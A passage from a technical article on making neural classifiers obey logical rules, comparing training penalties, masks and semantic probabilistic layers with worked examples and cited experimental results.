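| Mask in both | cross-entropy − (−ln Z) | masked softmax | No |

The engineer chooses a positive penalty weight ρ. Ordinary training corresponds to ρ = 0 and masked training to ρ = −1, so penalties and masks change the training loss in opposite directions.

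### The semantic loss

Researchers call the penalty −ln Z the semantic loss. It is zero when all the probability lies on allowed labels and grows without limit as their total probability approaches zero. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, describe it as the surprise of drawing an allowed answer from the network's probabilities. Rules that allow the same outputs give the same penalty, so it doesn't matter whether the rule is written as "no jaguars" or "leopard, serval or caracal".

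Computing the semantic loss does not require the true label, so a project with 500 labelled pictures and 100,000 unlabelled ones can apply it to all of them. Ahmed and colleagues tested this on networks that find entities in text and the relations between them, using rules about which types of entity each relation can connect. On ACE05, a collection of texts from mixed genres, with three labelled examples per relation, the F1 score was 4.9 out of 100 without the semantic loss and 12.0 with it. F1 combines the share of predicted relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the network finds. With 75 examples, the scores were 33.0 and 38.5.

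Self-training is a fairer comparison than the network without the penalty, which did not use the unlabelled text. In self-training, an optimiser fills in the missing labels with the most likely combination that obeys the rule, and the network trains on the result. The semantic loss beat self-training by 4.3 points with three examples and by 1.3 points with 75. But on texts from AI conferences, its lead grew from 2.9 to 9.9 points as labels were added, so the advantage doesn't always shrink with more labels.

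Like any penalty, the semantic loss does not guarantee that predictions obey the rule, because the program does not check the rule when it processes a new picture. Ahmed and colleagues measured how often penalised networks' predictions obeyed joint rules, which are rules about combinations of outputs. The networks had to find the shortest path through a small grid, complete a person's ranking of types of sushi, and find the route with the lowest total weight across a map from the game Warcraft II.

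| Task | Obeys the rule: no penalty | Obeys the rule: semantic loss | Fully correct: no penalty | Fully correct: semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 7.0% | 69.9% | 5.6% | 28.5% |
| Sushi ranking | 2.7% | 69.8% | 1.0% | 15.0% |
| Warcraft route | 56.9% | 67.4% | 44.8% | 50.9% |

The penalty helped on every task, but about three predictions in ten still broke the rule. Adding a second term, which rewards concentrating probability on one allowed output, raised compliance to 91.6, 96.0 and 69.8 percent on the three tasks, while exact masking would give 100 percent on all of them.

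### What a penalty gains and what it costs

Wang and colleagues explain why a penalty can help when labels are scarce. Let R be a network's average error, measured as one minus the probability of the true label, and let V be its average violation. Penalty training looks for the network that minimises R + ρV. Write R_ρ and V_ρ for the error and violation of that network, and V_min for the lowest violation that any candidate network can reach. The penalised network's total can't exceed that of the lowest-violation network, whose error is at most 1. Hence

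R_ρ + ρV_ρ ≤ 1 + ρV_min, and so V_ρ ≤ V_min + 1/ρ

With ρ = 20, the violation is within 0.05 of the lowest possible, so training only needs to consider networks within this bound, and unlabelled pictures are enough to identify them. This reduces overfitting because a smaller set of candidates contains fewer networks that fit a few hundred labels by luck.

The usual measure of this risk is Rademacher complexity, which describes how well the candidates can fit random labels. Wang and colleagues work out an example for a simple linear classifier and a rule that forbids one label. With four labels, as with the Kenyan camera, the penalty lowers their upper bound on the complexity by at most 7 percent. The benefit is greater when few of the candidate networks come close to the lowest violation.

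The cost of the penalty is bias. Let R₀ and V₀ be the error and violation of the most accurate candidate. The penalised network's total can't exceed this one's either, which gives Wang and colleagues' Proposition 3.2:

R₀ ≤ R_ρ ≤ R₀ + ρ(V₀ − V_min)

More data doesn't remove this bias, because the inequality applies to the best network for the penalised objective even with unlimited pictures. The error can reach the upper limit even if the rule is never wrong. A limited network may have to give up some accuracy on servals and caracals to learn not to answer "jaguar". The bias disappears if the most accurate candidate also violates the rule least, which is more likely with a flexible network and a reliable rule.

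### Training through the mask

Suppose training can choose among only three networks, with these average losses in nats on Kenyan pictures:

| Network | Cross-entropy | Semantic loss | Sum of the two | Cross-entropy with the mask on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.25 |

Ordinary training selects network A, which has the lowest cross-entropy. Penalty training with ρ = 1 selects B. Adding a mask at prediction lowers A's loss to 0.40, but training through the mask selects C, with a loss of 0.25. Network C is the best at telling the three African cats apart, and the mask corrects its main weakness, which is often misclassifying leopards as jaguars.

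Wang and colleagues state this generally for a rule that is never wrong (Proposition 4.6). Masked training minimises the cross-entropy minus the semantic loss, so the best masked model is generally not the best unmasked model with a mask added. Given unlimited data and perfect optimisation, masking in both training and prediction can't do worse than masking at prediction only. Its advantage is at most the semantic loss of the network that masked training produces, minus the lowest semantic loss of any candidate network. Here that limit is 0.43 nats and the actual advantage is 0.15 nats.

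The masked loss doesn't depend on jaguar's logit, so this objective neither encourages nor discourages a large violation, although Wang and colleagues write that it encourages one, in contrast to a penalty. Masked training therefore favors a high-violation network only if that network is better at ranking the allowed labels. A large enough network can learn both the rule and the differences between the allowed cats, so the advantage should shrink as networks grow.

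Masking does not reduce overfitting the way a penalty does. A soft mask subtracts the same amount from the same scores in every candidate network, and Wang and colleagues prove that this leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged.

### Using a penalty and a mask together

A hard mask in training makes a penalty on the masked probabilities pointless, because they already obey the rule. A soft mask leaves some probability on forbidden labels, so the two can be combined. In Theorem 5.1, Wang and colleagues start with an ordinary network whose log loss the soft mask would lower. Training with both the mask and a penalty then also gives a lower log loss than the ordinary network without a mask, provided that

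ρ < (S − μr) / S_μ − 1

Here S is the ordinary network's average semantic loss before the soft mask, S_μ is that loss after it, μ is the strength of the mask, and r is the rule error rate. Suppose the network gives jaguar a probability of 0.10 on every picture, the rule is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and μ is ln 5. The condition then allows any penalty weight below about 2.3. The theorem shows that a mask can make up for the penalty's bias, but not that using both beats using the mask alone.

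If the penalty comes first and the mask only at prediction, the penalty may leave the mask nothing to improve. A soft mask lowers log loss only if the network's violation exceeds r, and a strong penalty can push the violation below that level. By the bound on V_ρ, this is certain once

ρ ≥ 1 / (r − V_min)

provided that V_min is below r. This is Theorem 5.2. With r = 0.02 and V_min = 0, the threshold is 50. A much weaker penalty may have the same effect, because the bound allows for the worst possible error. If the rule is perfect, r is zero and the condition can never hold, so a mask can always remove whatever violation remains.

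### Testing all four designs at several network sizes

*Semantic Conditioning at Inference* gives a name to the prediction-only design that Roth and Yih had used in 2004. It reports that adding the rule at prediction lets a smaller network, or one with less training data, reach a given accuracy, and also raises the accuracy a network approaches as its resources grow. In a longer study, the same team compared all four designs on three image tasks:

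- MNIST, a set of pictures of handwritten digits. The network had ten yes-or-no outputs, and the rule was that exactly one must be "yes".
- CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 small pictures. The team used its 100 detailed classes together with its 20 broader ones, making 120 outputs. The rule was that each picture has one detailed class and the matching broader class, such as "crocodile" and "reptile".
- A sample of 100 ImageNet classes with the broader categories above them, making 271 outputs. The rule required each class to imply its parents and treated classes with no common descendants as mutually exclusive.

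The team used a simple convolutional network for MNIST and DenseNets, a larger type of image classifier, for the other tasks. They trained networks of several sizes for up to 100 passes through the data and repeated each run with different random seeds. They counted a prediction as correct only if every output was right.

On all three tasks and at every network size, both designs that enforced the rule at prediction significantly outperformed both that did not. The gains shrank as the networks grew, but appeared to level off above zero. Masking during training as well mostly made learning faster. The advantage over masking only at prediction was largest in the first passes through the data and much smaller later, and it was also smaller for larger networks. This fits the theory, in which a flexible network loses little by learning the rule through ordinary training.

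The MNIST result is weaker evidence than the other two. Conditioning ten independent yes-or-no outputs on exactly one "yes" gives the same probabilities as an ordinary softmax over their logits. The experiment therefore compares a standard digit classifier with one that can output "both 3 and 8" or no digit at all, which few engineers would build. The hierarchies are a more realistic test. All the training pictures also had labels, so the experiment didn't test penalties on unlabeled data, where they can help most.

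### Newer tests

Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, generated artificial tasks with randomly chosen logical rules, which let them vary the difficulty of the rule and the amount of data separately. In one design, a solver corrected each forbidden prediction by changing as few yes-or-no outputs as possible. Another, CCN+, had a correction layer that was active during training. A third, the sequential model, predicted the outputs one after another, so that each could depend on those before it, and did not use the rule. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a network that predicted the outputs independently.

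| Training examples | Solver at prediction | CCN+ in training | Sequential model, no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5.3 | +0.8 | +8.4 |
| 400 | +6.1 | 0.0 | +9.4 |
| 4,000 | +2.9 | −0.6 | +6.1 |
| 8,000 | +2.4 | −0.9 | +4.8 |
| 16,000 | +1.7 | −1.3 | +3.9 |

The solver helped at every dataset size, but its benefit mostly shrank as the data grew, much as the gains in the image experiments shrank with larger networks. These results may understate what a mask could do, because the solver counts changed outputs and ignores how confident the network was in each. The poor results for CCN+ are weak evidence about masked training, because CCN+ fixes violations by local adjustments instead of renormalising over the allowed combinations.

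The sequential model is a strong alternative to all of these designs. In a separate comparison of rules, it broke the rules that were hardest for the independent network in 1.1 percent of cases, compared with 10.5 percent for the independent network. It learned these rules from examples alone because it could represent how the outputs depend on one another. But it does not guarantee that every output follows the rule, and Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to it at prediction.

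For language models, masking during training as well as at prediction can matter much more. In *Constraint-Aware Training*, Kim (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on an artificial programming language. Each input listed 12 variable names from a pool of 61, followed by a function name that determined how often each of the 12 should come next. A network trained with a mask that allowed only the listed names had to learn just these frequencies, while one trained without a mask also had to learn to suppress the other 49 names, which changed from input to input.

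Kim proves that the second task requires a wider network, where width is the number of values that reach the last layer. Suppose the width is one and there are five names, of which any two may be allowed. Each logit is a fixed weight multiplied by the same single value, so the network can only keep the order of the five names, reverse it, or make them all equal. Some of the ten possible pairs can therefore never rank highest. With a mask, only the ratio within the allowed pair matters, and one value is enough to set it. In general, if any m names from a pool of at least 2m + 1 may be allowed, the last layer needs a width of m − 1 with the mask and 2m without it. When 12 names are allowed, those widths are 11 and 24.

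Networks trained with a mask had an excess loss (the loss above the lowest possible) of 0.01 nats at width 10 and 0.0004 nats at width 11. Networks trained and run without a mask had an excess loss above 0.8 nats at widths under 24, and it was still 0.054 nats at width 64. Adding a mask to these networks at prediction lowered their excess loss, but it remained higher than that of the mask-trained networks at every width.

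Kim also varied the amount of data, training 16 networks of each kind at each size. With the mask on at prediction for both kinds, the average excess losses were:

| Training examples | Ordinary training | Masked training |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 million | 0.0283 | 0.0004 |
| 7.2 million | 0.0115 | 0.0001 |
| 24 million | 0.0080 | 0.0001 |
| 36 million | 0.0073 | 0.0001 |

Masked training on 2.4 million examples beat ordinary training on 36 million by a wide margin, although 0.0073 nats is already a small loss. The advantage is probably much larger than in the image experiments because most of the difficulty in these tasks is in working out what the rule allows. In the image experiments, the rule consisted of fixed facts that a network learns early on, such as that crocodiles are reptiles. In another of Kim's tasks, the network had to evaluate an arithmetic formula to find out which names were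 allowed. Ordinary networks, tested without a mask, had an excess loss of 1.1 nats with two layers and 0.53 with eight. The masked networks did not need to evaluate the formula, and their loss was about 0.00003 nats at every depth.

Neither study included a penalty, but *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025) compared putting logic in the loss with building it into the network's architecture, on tasks such as adding handwritten numbers. Building it into the architecture worked best on every task, while putting it in the loss was only slightly better than using a plain network. Much of the architecture's advantage came from using the logic to do the addition, so the advantage wasn't due only to removing forbidden answers.

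Larger general-purpose models may reduce the need to build logic into training. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) compared networks trained with logic for one task against general multimodal models that were only prompted. The smallest general models did worse than the specialised networks, but the gap narrowed with size, and the largest did better on some tasks but still worse on two. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the remaining gap may be smaller now. The comparison concerns training, though, and a mask can still remove a large model's forbidden answers.

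### Computing cost and changes to the rule

For a single label, all of these designs add negligible computation, since Z is the sum of a few probabilities. With joint rules, the number of allowed combinations can be enormous. The semantic loss and masked training both require the total probability of the allowed combinations at every training step, whereas masking at prediction requires only the most probable one, which is usually easier to find. Approximating the total can misdirect training. According to AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), a calculation that covers only some of the allowed combinations may estimate the total well and still reverse the direction of some gradients. Penalty training adds no computation at prediction, while a mask adds some to every prediction.

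A rule applied only at prediction can change without retraining, as in the example of moving the camera to Brazil. This is useful when several projects share one large network but have different rules, and when the rule turns out to be wrong. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) describes a logical formula so strict that it allowed only 2 percent of the combinations the correct rule allows and excluded most of the labels in the training data.

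After masked training, tightening the rule is safer than loosening it. If caracals disappear from the area around the Kenyan camera, the engineer can forbid that label too, and the network keeps the odds it learned for leopard against serval. But if the reserve brings in jaguars, the engineer can't simply allow the label, because masked training never corrected its logit. The μRTS and Craftax agents had a similar problem when they ran without their masks.

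Masked training also makes the allowed mass less useful as a warning, because a very low value may come only from the logit that training left uncorrected. A penalty weakens the warning too, because it trains the network to give jaguar a low probability even on unlabelled pictures of jaguars.

For a wildlife classifier, ordinary training with a mask at prediction is a sensible default. A training penalty for breaking the rule is worth testing if there are few labels and many unlabelled pictures. Masked training makes more sense when the rule is permanent, hard to learn and quick to check, as the rules of a programming language often are.

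A compromise is to train on the masked loss plus λ times the semantic loss. Setting λ to 0 gives masked training, setting it to 1 gives ordinary training, and higher values add a penalty to ordinary training. A value of 0.1 would still push jaguar's logit down a little while leaving most of the training signal for the allowed cats. Kim points out that nested rules, such as a grammar check followed by a check on variable names, can each have their own weight, but Kim tested only the case where all the weights are zero.

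## How can a rule that links several outputs be enforced exactly?

So far, the camera network has assigned one label to each picture. Many classifiers instead make several yes-or-no predictions about each input, such as whether a picture shows a leopard and whether it shows a cat. Such a network has one logit z for each prediction and converts it into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because several predictions can be "yes" at once. A joint rule such as "leopard implies cat" limits which combinations of predictions are allowed.

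A mask on single labels can't express this rule. The rule forbids "leopard" together with "not cat", but allows either answer without the other. To block the pair, a mask on single labels would have to rule out "leopard" for every picture or force every picture to be labeled "cat". The mask therefore has to act on whole combinations of labels. With n yes-or-no labels there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is four for two labels, about a million for 20 and about a trillion for 40.

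### Conditioning on whole combinations

Suppose the network gives leopard a probability of 0.6 and cat 0.5, and treats the two answers as independent. The probability of each combination is then a product:

| Leopard | Cat | Base probability | Allowed | Conditioned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | Yes | 0.429 |
| Yes | No | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes | 0.286 |
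| No | No | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | Yes | 0.286 |

The forbidden combination has probability 0.3, so the allowed mass Z is 0.7, and dividing the allowed combinations' probabilities by Z gives the last column. This is the masked softmax applied to combinations instead of labels, so the earlier results still apply. The conditioned distribution is the nearest one that obeys the rule, and if the rule is right, the log loss for the whole combination falls by −ln Z, here 0.36 nats.

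Adding up the probabilities of the rows that contain a label gives its new probability, which is 0.429 for leopard and 0.714 for cat. Conditioning reverses the order given by the base network, which had rated leopard as more probable than cat even though every leopard is a cat.

### The most probable combination and thresholded labels

The program still has to choose an answer. The most probable combination is "leopard and cat", at 0.429. But if the program accepts each label whose conditioned probability exceeds 0.5, it outputs "cat, no leopard", which has a probability of only 0.286.

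The two choices optimise different measures, so neither is a mistake. The most probable combination has the best chance of being entirely correct, which researchers call an exact match. Thresholding minimises the expected number of wrong labels, which is 0.714 for "cat, no leopard" and 0.857 for "leopard and cat". The Hamming score expresses this second measure as the share of individual labels that are right.

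Thresholding can also break the rule, even after exact conditioning. Suppose exactly one of leopard, serval and caracal must be "yes", and the network gives each a probability of 1/3. The three allowed combinations are equally likely, so each label still has a probability of 1/3 after conditioning. Thresholding at 0.5 therefore sets all three labels to "no", a combination that has zero probability under the conditioned distribution.

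Some rules don't have this problem. Every allowed combination that includes leopard also includes cat, so after conditioning, leopard can't be more probable than cat or pass a threshold that cat fails. For rules in general, only choosing a whole combination guarantees an allowed answer.

### Listing the combinations

When the output values can combine in only a few ways, the network can have one output for each combination. Konstantinov and Utkin illustrate this with two species of woodpecker, two head colours and three bill shapes, which make 12 combinations. Their rule says that a bird with a red head and a dagger-shaped or all-purpose bill is a red-headed woodpecker. This forbids two combinations, both green woodpeckers. One design computes 12 logits and masks the two forbidden ones. The other, the admissible-state head, has only ten outputs and applies a softmax to them. To find the probability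 of a red head, it adds the probabilities of the allowed combinations that include one.

A separate logit for each combination lets the network learn any pattern among the labels, which independent outputs can't do. But before training, the program has to check every combination to find the allowed ones. Konstantinov and Utkin shorten the list by merging values that the rule treats alike. If red is the only head colour a rule mentions, all the other colours can share one entry, and a separate output can tell them apart afterwards.

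The method was tested on 5,000 handwritten digits coloured white or blue, where the class depended on the colour and on whether the digit was odd or even. The admissible-state head did better than independent outputs when few of the labels were available. The two did about equally well when half were available, as one would expect if the rule makes up for missing labels.

For longer lists they propose describing the allowed label probabilities by inequalities instead. For each clause of the rule, such as "A or B", the probabilities of its parts must add up to at least 1. This is weaker than the rule, though they present it as equivalent. Suppose at least two of three labels must be "yes". The rule then has three clauses, one for each pair, and probabilities of 0.5 for all three labels satisfy every inequality. But the average number of "yes" answers would then be 1.5, and every allowed combination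 has at least two, so no distribution over allowed combinations could produce those probabilities.

### Why the total is hard to compute

In logic, a model of a formula is a combination that satisfies it (not a neural network). Computing Z, the sum of the probabilities of all the models, is called weighted model counting. Masked training and the semantic loss both require computing Z at every step.

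No fast method is known for computing Z in general. If every label has probability 1/2, each of the 2ⁿ combinations has probability 1/2ⁿ, so multiplying Z by 2ⁿ gives the number of allowed combinations. A program that always computed Z quickly could therefore quickly count the solutions of any logical formula. This makes computing Z #P-hard (pronounced "sharp-P hard"), which means it is at least as hard as every problem of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly.

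Rankings are a concrete case. Let p(i, j) be the network's probability that item i takes place j, and let the rule be that each item gets one place and each place one item. Then

Z = Πᵢⱼ (1 − p(i, j)) · Σ_σ Πᵢ p(i, σ(i)) / (1 − p(i, σ(i)))

where σ runs over all possible rankings and σ(i) is the place of item i. The sum is a function known as the permanent, applied to the table of odds. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow explains that the permanent is as hard as any counting problem in #P, even for tables of zeros and ones. The determinant, which differs only in the signs of its terms, is easy. In November 2026 Anthropic published a proof that no scheme of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the number of items. Whether some other kind of program could do it in polynomial time is still open.

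Finding the most probable combination is often much easier. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia, 2024) gives the difficulty of both tasks for common kinds of rule, assuming independent outputs. In this table, "hard" means that no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

| Rule | Most probable combination | Total probability Z |
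|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy where each class has at most one parent | Fast | Fast |
| Hierarchy where a class may have several parents | Fast | Hard |
| Hierarchy plus any list of mutually exclusive pairs | Hard | Hard |
| At least, at most or exactly k of n labels | Fast | Fast |
| Pairings in which nothing is paired twice | Fast | Hard |
| Routes through one-way links that form no loops | Fast | Fast |
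| Routes that never revisit a point, where loops exist | Hard | Hard |

For pairings and for hierarchies where a label can have several parents, masking at prediction scales to thousands of labels, but masked training and the semantic loss do not. Training with such a rule requires approximating Z or keeping the problem small.

A rule over a huge number of combinations can still be easy to enforce if it allows few of them. Suppose each class in a hierarchy has at most one parent, and two classes exclude each other, as cats and dogs do, unless one is an ancestor of the other. Each allowed answer is then either empty or made up of one class and all its ancestors. A hierarchy of 1,000 classes has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, but only 1,001 are allowed, and a program can list them directly.

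### From a formula to a circuit

Other rules allow too many combinations to list, but have enough structure that Z can be computed without listing them. A program called a compiler rewrites the rule's logical formula as a circuit, a network of simple operations that reuses intermediate results. The circuit takes the probabilities of individual labels as input and outputs Z.

The formula for "leopard implies cat" is "not leopard, or cat". Replacing "or" with addition gives 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9, which is wrong because it counts pictures with a cat but no leopard twice. The compiler avoids this by splitting the formula into two cases that can't both be true:

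(leopard and cat) or (not leopard and (cat or not cat))

Now "and" can become multiplication and "or" addition:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.7

This is the correct Z. To find the most probable combination, the program runs the same circuit but replaces each sum with a maximum. The first case gives 0.3 and the second gives 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the maximum is 0.3. Tracing that value back through the circuit leads to "leopard and cat".

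*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) accordingly defines a circuit without fixing its operations, so that one structure can serve both logic and probability. The arithmetic is right only if the structure meets certain conditions:

- *Determinism*: at most one input of each sum can be true for a given combination. The first attempt, which gave 0.9, broke this condition.
- *Decomposability*: the inputs of each product have no label in common. A product of "leopard" with itself would give 0.36, when the correct probability is 0.6.
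- *Smoothness*: all the inputs of a sum cover the same labels. The part "cat or not cat" looks redundant, since it adds up to 1. But without it the second case would have a value of 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the search for the most probable combination would wrongly prefer "no leopard".

When all three hold, the program evaluates each operation once, so computing Z and finding the best combination each take time proportional to the size of the circuit.

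Factoring reduces the computation. In *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022) compile the rule that cats and dogs are both animals. A circuit for this rule can split on "animal". If "animal" is "yes", "cat" and "dog" are both free, which gives a product of two small sums. If it is "no", both must be "no". With every probability at 0.5, Z is 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625, which matches the five of eight combinations that the rule allows. With 30 species instead of two, the rule allows more than a billion combinations, but the circuit grows by only a few operations per species.

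Rules about how many labels are "yes" also compile into small circuits. For "exactly one of three", the circuit processes the labels in order and counts the "yes" labels so far. If each label has a 1/3 probability of being "yes", the count after two labels is equally likely to be 0 or 1, with probability 4/9 each. The third label must be "yes" in the first case and "no" in the second, so Z is 4/9 × 1/3 + 4/9 × 2/3 = 4/9. For "exactly k of n", the circuit needs roughly n × k partial results instead of 2ⁿ combinations.

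A general compiler works in much the same way. It splits on one label after another, simplifies what remains and reuses any sub-formula it has already compiled. Ledaguenel and colleagues cite a bound on the circuit's size that is proportional to n · 2ʷ for a rule written as a list of clauses, where w is the treewidth, a measure of how far the connections between labels are from forming a tree. A hierarchy with one parent per class has a treewidth of 1. The circuit is exponentially large in the worst case, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that rules from real applications often contain repeated sub-problems that keep it small.

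The compiler runs once, before training, and the same circuit is then used for every picture. The circuit also runs well on graphics processors because its steps are the same each time. Those fixed steps are a drawback when the program needs only the best combination, since a solver can use the particular probabilities to skip most of the search. Of the two methods, only the solver is practical for large pairing problems. Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that pairings have no compact circuit of this kind, although finding the best pairing is easy.

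### Semantic probabilistic layers

Conditioning removes forbidden combinations, but it doesn't correct the relative probabilities of the allowed ones, which independent outputs often get wrong. Suppose that half of the blurry herd pictures from the Kenyan camera show both zebras and wildebeest, which graze together, and half show neither. Independent outputs can do no better than give each animal a probability of 0.5, which puts half of the total probability on pictures with only one of them. A mask doesn't correct this error, because no rule forbids a zebra without a wildebeest.

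Ahmed and colleagues replace the network's last layer with one that can learn such patterns and also enforces the rule. They call it a semantic probabilistic layer, and its formula is

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ q(y | x) · c(x, y)

where y is a whole combination and the sum runs over all of them. The factor c is 1 if the rule allows y and 0 otherwise, and q is a learned distribution over combinations. This is still the masked model, but q no longer has to be a product of separate probabilities.

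Both factors are circuits. The simplest choice for q is a weighted average of several sets of independent outputs. For the herd pictures, two sets are enough. The first gives each animal a probability of 0.99, the second gives each animal 0.01, and each set has a weight of 0.5. The average gives a probability of 0.49 to "both", 0.49 to "neither" and only 0.02 to the two mixed cases combined. The earlier layers of the network compute the weights and probabilities separately for each picture.

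To find Z for such an average, the program runs the constraint circuit once for each set and averages the results. More elaborate circuits for q must be compatible with c, meaning that wherever both multiply over the same group of labels, they divide the group in the same way. Ahmed and colleagues state in Theorem 3.1 that the program can then compute the formula in time proportional to the size of q multiplied by the size of c. The tutorial *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) stresses that the conditions that keep the sums manageable also restrict which kinds of network can be built.

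When the program averages several sets, its search for the most probable combination is no longer exact. Suppose two sets with equal weights give three allowed combinations the probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, 0.4, 0.5. The averages are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so the second combination is best. But if the program instead takes the larger of the two weighted probabilities for each combination, it gets 0.25, 0.2 and 0.25, and picks the first or the third. Ahmed and colleagues accept this approximation for speed. The answer may not be the most probable combination, but it still obeys the rule because forbidden combinations have zero probability in every set.

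Another version uses a single circuit. The network learns weights for the sums in the constraint circuit, and a softmax at each sum makes its weights add up to 1. In the circuit for "leopard implies cat", one weight sets the probability of leopard, and another sets the probability of cat when there is no leopard. These two weights can describe any distribution over the three allowed combinations, and Z is always 1, so it doesn't have to be computed. But the number of weights depends on the rule, so a simple rule may leave the network too little freedom. In that case, Ahmed and colleagues add copies of parts of the circuit, which again makes the search for the best combination approximate.

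### Results on paths, rankings and hierarchies

Ahmed and colleagues tested the layer on the grid, sushi and Warcraft tasks described earlier. The grid is 4 by 4, with a third of its links removed. In the sushi task, the network sees how a person ranks six types and must rank the other four. The Warcraft maps are 12 by 12. The share of predictions that were entirely correct, in percent, was:

| Task | Independent outputs | Semantic loss | Semantic probabilistic layer |
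|---|---|---|---|
| Grid path | 5.6 | 28.5 | 37.6 |
| Sushi ranking | 1.0 | 15.0 | 20.8 |
| Warcraft route | 55.0 | 59.4 | 78.2 |

Every prediction from the new layer obeyed the rule. We can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain comes from learned correlations, because none of the competitors used a mask at prediction time. A mask alone would probably have helped a lot on the sushi task, because only 24 of the 65,536 combinations are valid rankings. Picking one of those 24 at random would be right 4.2 percent of the time, which is more often than the plain network was.

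On the Warcraft maps, the layer had a slightly lower Hamming score than the plain network, 96.3 against 97.7 percent. A route that differs from the best one in several places can be almost as good, but the Hamming score counts every differing link as an error. The plain network gets more individual links right but often fails to produce a connected route.

Ledaguenel and colleagues point out that the rule in this experiment also limited the length of routes. To keep the computation manageable, Ahmed and colleagues allowed only routes of up to 29 links, the longest in the training data. The layer would give a longer correct route a probability of zero, so the "perfect" rule may exclude some correct routes.

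The tests on hierarchies are better evidence about correlations, because the competing method also obeyed the rule every time. That method, a hierarchical classifier by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, gives each class a score at least as high as those of its subclasses. The twelve data sets covered gene functions, medical images, microalgae and emails, with between 56 and 4,130 classes. The new layer had significantly more exact matches on eleven of them and about the same number on the twelfth. Exact matches rose from 48.2 to 58.7 percent on the microalgae and from 79.8 to 86.1 percent on one set of medical images. Its Hamming scores were mostly a little lower, as one would expect from a method that picks whole combinations.

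On the eight gene data sets, however, even the better method got fewer than 8 percent of the combinations entirely right, although all of its answers were consistent with the hierarchy.

### Compiling an ontology

Engineers rarely want to write a long logical formula by hand, and in many fields experts have already recorded the rules in an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations that can hold between them. Lazzari, Presutti and Vergari (2026), in *To Neuro-Symbolic Classification and Beyond by Compiling Description Logic Ontologies*, show how to turn an ontology into a circuit. In their example, the concepts are artist and record label. Artists can influence other artists and sign to labels, and nothing is both an artist and a label. A program that reads biographies should therefore never conclude that Dischord Records, a label, influenced The Smiths.

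An ontology contains statements about everything in its domain, but a circuit needs a fixed list of yes-or-no inputs. The method therefore describes two things at a time: the concepts that apply to the first, those that apply to the second, and the relations from one to the other. It starts with a formula that allows too many descriptions, then repeatedly removes those that can't occur in any world consistent with the ontology. Even the small music example needs 14 inputs.

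Lazzari and colleagues tested the circuits on an artificial ontology with ten concepts and five relations. Networks had to classify two entities and find the relations between them, after training on 1,000 examples. The four data sets differed in how noise blurred the observations. The share of entirely correct predictions, in percent, was:

| Data set | Plain network | Semantic loss (best of three weights) | Semantic probabilistic layer |
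|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 25.6 |
| 4 | 16.4 | 15.2 | 29.1 |

Networks trained with the semantic loss satisfied the ontology in at least 97.8 percent of cases but were rarely more accurate than the plain network. The layer's advantage therefore probably comes more from modelling the labels jointly than from satisfying the rule. Another system, DeepProbLog, satisfied the ontology almost perfectly but got only 2 to 5 percent of the predictions right.

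The figures for how often the plain network obeyed the rule are harder to trust. They range from 0.7 to 30.7 percent, and on data sets 3 and 4 they are lower than the percentage of its predictions that were entirely correct. This should be impossible, because the researchers generated the data from the compiled circuit, so every correct prediction should obey the ontology. Generating the data this way also meant that the rule was never wrong, which is true of few real ontologies.

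Sometimes the types of the two entities are already known, for example from a database, and the network only has to find the relations. The program then fixes the circuit's inputs for those types and computes the best combination of the rest. On the first data set this gave 23.1 percent exact matches, compared with 14.5 percent for a plain network that received the same facts. The semantic loss made almost no difference to accuracy or to how often the predictions obeyed the ontology.

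On a graphics processor, a compiled circuit checked large collections of facts almost a thousand times as fast as two standard reasoning programs, although those programs also handle richer kinds of logic. But the average number of clauses in the formula to be compiled grows exponentially with the size of the ontology, and the time and memory needed for compiling can in turn grow exponentially with the size of the formula. Lazzari and colleagues tried ontologies with 5 to 25 concepts, and some did not compile within the ten-minute limit. They used the original compiler for this type of circuit, so a newer one might do better, but ontologies in medicine can have hundreds of thousands of concepts.

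## What can be done when exact enforcement is too slow?

Exact conditioning becomes impractical when a rule takes too long to compile, or when its circuit is too large to run at every training step. A user who needs only one allowed answer doesn't need to compute Z, the total probability of all allowed combinations. Several kinds of network layer skip that calculation and correct the outputs directly. They are usually faster and still guarantee that the answer obeys the rule, though what counts as "the answer" depends on the layer.

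### Raising the parent's score

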